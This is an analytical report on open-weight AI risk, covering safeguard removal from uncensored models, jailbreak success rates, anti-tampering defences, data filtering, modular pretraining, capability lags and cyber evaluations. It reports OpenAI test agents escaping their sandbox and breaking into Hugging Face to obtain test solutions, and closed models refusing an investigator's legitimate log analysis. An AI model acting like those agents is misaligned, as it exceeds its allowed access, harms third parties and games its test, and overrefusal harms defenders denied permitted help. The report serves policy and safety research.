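Many of these uploads are copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (sets of files published together), a higher total because it covers every method of removing safeguards. Only 3,471, or 28 per cent, were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed versions, and the rest were blends of several models or datasets that the researchers classed as malicious.

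The compressed versions still matter because they run on cheaper hardware. The skill needed to remove refusals offers little protection, because once one person has altered a model, others can download the result. The researchers found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended a model of this kind.

Download counts come a little closer to measuring use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That is about 179 million downloads in total, but one person or automated program can download the same model many times. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5 per cent of these models as not suitable for all audiences.

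None of these counts measures the resulting harm, and the evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended an abliteration tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Other people use such models for security research, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the tools, compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what it may answer.

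### What Z.ai could have done differently

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. Much of this result reflects how Z.ai trained the model, and a closed model with the same training and no other safeguards would have refused just as little. The result is therefore weaker evidence against open weights than it may seem.

American officials found more mixed results. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, without removing the refusals. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software that runs code in Chrome. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese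 models.

Both evaluations can be right. Z.ai seems to have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse people who announce a criminal purpose, but not to refuse technical work that attackers and defenders both request. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more requests, but it would then have turned away some legitimate security researchers.

Z.ai could have taken other precautions while still releasing the weights. It could have put classifiers on its own hosted service, published a safety framework for GLM-5.2 (The Next Web says it did not), or tested a version with the refusals removed and reported the results. Developers rarely do the last of these. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. It was OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight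 AI Model Risk Management*.

None of this would have let Z.ai control private copies, and better refusal training would have helped only until someone published an altered version.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

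The safeguards in the released model were still weak. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Delaying the release longer might have made the model's refusals harder to bypass, but anyone with the weights could still have removed them.

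### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One method simulates an attacker's changes during training and adjusts the model until those changes stop working. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics so that it cannot give a useful answer.

Developers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other people attack them, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and that the longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

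Circuit breaking can fail even without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. They also trained models on documents about dangerous biology that Claude had rewritten to include false facts. This gave no clear benefit over leaving the subject out, and it often raised the models' scores on a test of the real knowledge. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

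### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that has never learned something cannot recall it, however thoroughly someone removes its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues, from the open-model research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, tested this by removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining. They used two filters:

1. A program looked for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. About 91 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a second look.
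2. A small classifier, which had learned from examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. These made up between 8 and 10 per cent of the total and included a lot of harmless science.

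The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. On questions that came without a list of possible answers to compare, the models trained on filtered data did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as earlier defences had. It was less effective when the researchers gave the models a text containing the answer.

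| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the missing biology | Held for about 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner | Held |
| Giving the model a text that contains the answer | Failed | Held | Held |
| Fine-tuning and giving it the text | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A serious attacker could easily afford even 10,000 steps. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost $136 if each processor rented for $4 an hour. Training ten times as long would cost $1,360. A frontier model would cost more to fine-tune because it is far larger.

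Good training material may be harder to get. The researchers used an existing collection of fairly harmless documents. Its creators had spent more than $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests. Documents with real instructions for weapons would probably be harder to assemble. But an attacker would need to succeed only once, because anyone could then download the retrained model.

Casper and colleagues note that filtering proved ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, and suggest that the details of the filter may matter a great deal. Developers seldom publish those details, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one filter works and another fails.

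### When the user supplies the knowledge

Filtering cannot stop a user from giving the model the information that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. A user could also supply a textbook or connect the model to a search engine.

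This weakness is smaller than it first appears. If a search engine can find the dangerous information, a person can find it too, so the model adds less. Experts search their own field better than outsiders, who may not know which papers matter or notice when one is wrong. A model without the background knowledge may have the same difficulty, though Casper and colleagues knew of no one who had tested this directly in large models.

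Filtering could therefore be useful against novices, even if it does little against experts who already have the papers. The tests so far measure only whether a model can answer questions, not how much less a filtered model would help someone in a laboratory.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. It has done poorly with general behaviour such as toxic language, and models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so removing documents does not prevent either.

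Much of dangerous biology consists of specialised facts, such as how a particular virus spreads. A developer can remove many of them and still have a model that writes good software and answers most science questions. Hacking depends more on skills that ordinary programmers also use. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, understand what it does and spot the mistake, and a programmer has to do the same to fix it. Removing everything that teaches those skills would ruin the model for programming, which is one of the main reasons customers want it.

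In a cyber attack, the user also supplies more of what the model needs. A biology question may depend on a fact the model never learned, but a request to find a software flaw usually comes with the program that contains it. The model can then try an attack in a test environment, see what went wrong and try again, whereas checking a biological answer this way requires a laboratory.

Moonshot's own test fits this explanation, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of the ability when the company removed cybersecurity data from its training. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

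### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to parts that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology, for example, changes the virology module more often than the general weights, so most of the virology knowledge collects in the module. A developer could publish the model without that module and give vetted laboratories a version that includes it.

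A single GRAM training run on four subjects gives 16 possible versions, because the developer can keep or delete each module independently. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the model strongly resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. When a different method was used to erase knowledge from a finished model, the same fine-tuning test restored almost all of it. GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels.

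The cybersecurity result is weak evidence about the model's ability to hack. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text on each subject and compared it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.5 means it predicted the text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. A model might predict security articles badly and still find a flaw in a program, because it learned to program from the general data. Deleting a module also does not stop a user from supplying the missing text.

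Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, the largest with 5 billion weights. Deleting the virology module set the larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size, but they still knew more virology afterward than the smaller ones did. GLM-5.3 has 64 times as many weights as the largest of these models. The researchers also haven't yet worked out how to teach a modular model to follow instructions, which any commercial chatbot must do.

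Amodei cited the research in his July statement as a promising way to make open models safer. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its commercial models, and is not sure it ever will.

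## How far open models trail closed ones, and what a release adds

Because users can usually strip the safeguards from published weights, the case for keeping a model closed depends on how long attackers must wait for an equally capable open model. Premise 3 is that the wait is long enough to be useful. Measurements from 2026 range from about two to seven months, depending on the skill and the counting method. That gives defenders some time to act in cybersecurity, but there is much less evidence for biology.

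Researchers usually calculate a lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as an open one and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. He got 93 days when he counted to 3 December instead, because no better open model had appeared by then. A lag counted to the present day grows until someone publishes a better open model, so two careful studies of the same models can produce different lags.

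Raschka's figures show no steady trend in how far open models trail closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These are lags in general ability, and a model can be close to the frontier overall but further behind in the skills an attacker needs.

### AISI's cyber tests

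AISI's estimate of four to seven months for cyber ability comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as breaking encryption or attacking a website. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

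The other test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

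The earlier estimate of a six-to-ten-month lag comes from AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI has published few details of those tests, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the lag has shrunk.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Nobody defends the simulated network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that reaches step 11 there might not get as far on a well-defended company network. But AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, and it thinks the results slightly understate what they can do.

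### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses.

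| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | About 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full code execution, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten runs | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

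*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench without naming the models. The scores probably understate the practical difference, because an attacker usually wants full control of the target. The American models took full control on about half the tasks, while Kimi K3 never did and earned all of its 32 per cent from the earlier stages.

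The testers switched off the classifiers and other safeguards around the American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This is the right way to compare ability, but ordinary customers, who face those safeguards, cannot easily get the performance behind the 76 per cent.

An attacker who can't get past those safeguards may therefore do better with Kimi K3, even though it is a much weaker model, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This attacker's best alternative before July was probably something like GLM-5.2. Switching from that to Kimi K3 meant an improvement from step 11 to step 17, so a release can add risk even when the model is far behind the frontier.

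Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, so it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help once someone has given it access. One success is only a very rough guide to how often it would do so. The assessment was also preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability uses ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report that month, so small differences between scores mean little.

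Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models, reached similar conclusions with its own tests. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it reports that Kimi K3 did well on self-contained tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in its set of longer attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of those challenges by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 made progress on the hardest tests, which required finding new flaws in real software, but completed none of them.

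### Later measurements

In October, the research organisation Epoch AI compared open and closed models on an index that combines several cyber tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

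This lag looks longer than the one AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, partly because Epoch appears to have counted to October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. The lag from March or April to GLM-5.3's release in August was roughly four to five months, so the two studies may agree more closely than their headline figures suggest.

Epoch's comparison also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 76 per cent the leading American models averaged in July. If the scores are comparable, open models took a little over three months from the joint assessment to reach that level. But Moonshot may have run the benchmark differently, and the best closed models had also improved by then.

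Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability, up slightly from its late-2025 estimate of three months. AISI, however, found that the lag in cyber ability was shrinking.

| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
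| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, counted to October |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

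### Why the lag depends on the skill

These figures are mixed on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability, while Epoch's figures suggest the opposite. The size of the gap seems to depend more on the length of the task than on its subject.

A long attack gives a model many chances to go wrong, so a small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large difference in how often the model finishes. A model that succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time would finish a 32-step chain 52 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 93 per cent of the time would finish only 10 per cent of the time. Irregular likewise concluded that open models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack basic knowledge of cybersecurity.

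Public tests can also make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Some of the wider gap may come from PortBench being harder. But developers can also train a model to do well on a public test, or accidentally include its answers in the training data, which they can't do with a private test.

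Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 for well-known tests at the expense of broader ability (*Import AI 465*). Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers believe this, but the PortBench result suggests that at least one open model has this problem.

Combining many tests into one score hides these differences. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds with this probability:

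p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. On the scale in CAISI's charts, 400 points more ability means ten times the odds, so a model 400 points better would have a 91 per cent chance at the same task. The formula lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it gives each model only one ability score, so it can't show that a model is better than another at short tasks but worse at long ones. A defender worried about attacks on whole networks would learn more from the network test than from the combined score.

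Developers also choose what to train their models on. Moonshot removed cyber data from K3.1 Pro's training. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did worse in cyber tests than in other tests.

The lag also changes when closed models improve suddenly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the years since 2022 into three periods, each starting with a large advance by a closed developer that rivals then worked out how to copy. The time open models took to catch up with the first closed model halved with each new period. If this continues, defenders will have much less time after the next advance.

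Three periods are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the researchers, who work for the market research firm SemiAnalysis, had to choose which models and tests represented each one. They also measured how quickly open models matched the closed model that began each period. Closed developers kept improving their models in the meantime, so open models could catch up with an older model faster while staying just as far behind the newest.

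### What open models cost to run

Open models are cheaper to run, which partly makes up for their lower ability. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Two other comparisons used short tasks that both models always solved. In the first, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

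AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models elsewhere. An attacker who bought access at those prices would use a hosted service, which could keep records and close the account. Running the model on private hardware avoids those controls but may cost more, especially for someone who needs it only occasionally.

Low prices let attackers try many times. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is one in ten, an attacker would need 22 independent runs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with two runs for a closed model that succeeds seven times in ten. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 runs would cost about $1,000, which many criminals could afford. In a real network, though, the failed attacks would give defenders plenty of warning.

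An attacker can often practise in private instead. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have needed to click only once. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

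Premise 3 has held so far for the most demanding cyber attacks. No open model in the independent tests matched the best closed models of its time, and catching up took months. But an attacker doesn't always need the best model, and GLM-5.3 could build serious attacks while still well behind the frontier. Keeping newer models closed makes little difference to someone who can already download a model good enough for such attacks.

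### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to estimate the marginal risk of release, as well as how far the model trails closed ones. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is the best-known attempt by a developer to estimate that risk.

Wallace and colleagues assumed that someone would fine-tune the model for harm, so they first fine-tuned it that way themselves. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats while it had access to a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

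OpenAI had already placed o3, a closed model, below its "High" risk level in both areas. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which suggests that it was below that level too. The comparison with other open-weight models was a more direct test of marginal risk. The altered gpt-oss barely beat them in biology, and the comparison helped persuade Wallace and colleagues that the release would add little harm.

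The method imitates what a capable attacker would do, but it measures test scores rather than uplift, because nobody compared people who had the model with people who did not. Capture-the-flag challenges are also simpler than attacks on real companies.

### How the baseline rises

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, but this comparison has a "boiling frog" problem because the baseline rises with every release. Once gpt-oss was released, it became part of the baseline for the next developer.

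CAISI's results on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, show how this can add up. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, solved 26.7 per cent of the tasks, and an updated version in May solved 36.0. The unaltered gpt-oss solved 42.2 in August, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5 in November. Steps of less than ten points each nearly doubled the score in ten months. The rise was less regular on another test, Cybench, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0, below the earlier gpt-oss at 49.5.

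The rising baseline means that no single developer is responsible for the total increase, though it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss.

A developer can also make its release look safer by comparing it with more capable models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes Moonshot's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a model as good as GPT-6 Astra and still meet its standard, even though people with the weights could remove the kind of safeguards that Astra's users face.

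How much K3.1 Pro's release added depends on which models it is compared with. It scored below the closed models Opus 5.5 and Astra on ExploitBench, so it added nothing beyond what they could already do. But it scored more than 40 points above the 32 per cent that AISI and CAISI measured for Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Different testers produced those two scores. The comparison with Kimi K3 is the relevant one for an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards on closed models, while the comparison with closed models is more relevant for a state agency that can jailbreak them.

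### Evidence from biology

The lags that AISI and Epoch found in cyber may not hold for biology. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) offers some evidence on biology. It found that this open model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons. In cyber attack, the model trailed frontier models at finding and exploiting flaws on its own.

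Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, 47 days after GPT-5.2 and 64 days after Opus 4.5. By these tests, the lag on dangerous knowledge was about two months or less, which is shorter than most estimates of the lag on cyberattacks. This would make sense if biology tests mostly measure knowledge, which a model can show in one answer, while network attacks take many steps in a row.

High scores on written tests may be weak evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. A novice who receives good instructions still has to keep cells alive, avoid contamination and notice when something has gone wrong. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 is even weaker evidence, because it measured how often and in how much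 detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. They assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet without AI. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

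This is the best available evidence that a model's knowledge does not automatically make a novice competent. But the percentages correspond to only about four people finishing with AI and five without, so one or two more successes with AI would have reversed the result. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent range from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't rule out that they doubled the success rate.

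The trial is even weaker evidence about current models. On Epoch's general index, o3 scored 147 and Claude Opus 4 scored 143, which put them among the leading models of mid-2025. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had reached 152. Anyone can now download a model that is better, at least in general, than the ones a novice could have used when the trial took place. A newer model might be better at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment or planning the next attempt, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

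A future trial could measure marginal risk directly by dividing novices into three groups. The first would use only the internet, the second would also have the best open model already available, and the third would have the internet and the new model with its refusals removed. Comparing the third group with the first would show the new model's uplift over the internet, and comparing it with the second would show what its release would add. To reliably detect a rise in the completion rate from 6 to 12 per cent, each group would need about 350 people, more than four times the size of each group in the 2026 trial. The researchers would also need harmless tasks similar enough to the dangerous ones for the results to apply to both.

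## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access

Attackers and defenders get a new open-weight model on the same day, so the harm from a release depends partly on which group can use it better. The signatories of the July 2026 letter wanted defenders to have models as capable as the attackers', while Dario Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. Premise 4, that defenders use their head start to make repairs, is closer to Amodei's view.

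Neither side offered measurements. The evidence from 2026 suggests that Amodei is probably right about biology, and about cyberattacks in the first months after a large advance. But defenders can gain the advantage in cybersecurity once they have developed and installed enough patches.

### What each side has to do with a software flaw

An attacker who finds a flaw has to write a program that exploits it and reach one vulnerable computer. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, release it, and get the owners of the affected computers to install it. A model can help both sides find flaws faster. It can also write fixes, but checking and installing them still takes people's time.

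Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers find ten of them at random. If defenders have found 500 but repaired only 50, an average of 9.5 of the attackers' ten flaws will still be exploitable. If defenders have repaired all 500, the average falls to five.

People who use similar tools often find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where a researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found 18 cases where someone had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Attackers would probably have found the same flaws, so this overlap makes each repair more useful and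 a backlog of unrepaired flaws more dangerous.

Attackers can also use a repair to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old version of a program with the new one. Lee's test with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed that an open model can turn published fixes into attacks. Google's security researchers have since found at least one real operation that does this without a human, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Anyone who takes a month to install an update could be exposed for most of that month.

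### How fast each side moved in 2026

Attackers are exploiting software flaws faster. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws that were first reported as exploited in the first half of the year. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the company's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. VulnCheck also found that attackers exploited 23 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of publication.

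Faster patching would not have helped in those cases, because the attackers exploited the flaws before patches existed. For example, a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages companies' virtual machines, for more than two months before Broadcom released a fix. Cases like this are the best support for the letter's argument, since a defender with a good enough model might have found the flaw first.

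But exploitation has not kept pace with discovery. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 per cent a year later. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that frontier models are currently "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

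VulnCheck (2026) cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw is published, so recent flaws may look safer than they are. The figures also come from months when Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their strongest cyber models from the public, so they don't show what attackers would have done with free copies of those models. Garrity's conclusion therefore supports restricted access at least as well as open release.

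Large software companies have fixed far more flaws than before. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

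Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have had more trouble. Anthropic scans their code and reports the vulnerabilities it finds to the people who maintain each project. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
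|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a fix doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic's models had also flagged thousands of other possible flaws that nobody had yet checked.

Waiting for a maintainer to have time can take longer than writing a repair. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers were so short of time that they had asked it to slow down. Companies that scanned their own code didn't have to wait for volunteers. They fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, rather than Mythos.

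False reports add to the maintainers' work. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without that review, often because the maintainers had asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

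The same article reports that Garrity found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. Anthropic searches for fixes that maintainers didn't announce, which may explain part of the difference. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The company now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the details.

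Repairs also have to reach users. In November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using. Tenable (2026), which sells software for managing security flaws, reports that organisations in general are taking longer to patch flaws of this kind. Canonical now lets some customers of its Ubuntu operating system install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished testing them. This saves time but increases the risk that a patch will break something.

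Premise 4 is therefore partly true. Defenders who controlled their own software used the early access well, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source projects still have no known repair. Early access helps defenders more if someone also pays for the repairs. Releasing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have brought those projects more reports and let attackers use the model immediately.

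### The Hugging Face break-in

Defenders also need models when they respond to attacks, and closed models failed one victim in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, could build cyber attacks. OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the classifiers that customers face.

The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got around this by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with program packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to break into its production systems and get them.

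Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers, and that the agents then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

Its investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They sent the logs to two leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026) because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the passwords in the logs inside the company.

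Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block a defender in an emergency, and that a model on the defender's own computers is a useful backup. Hugging Face advises other companies to have one ready. Its business depends on open models, so it benefits from this advice, but it also wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

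The incident gives less support to the letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks, yet it could analyse an attack by much stronger models. The investigators needed only a competent model that would do the work. Detecting the agents sooner, or finding the flaws before the agents did, might have required a more capable one.

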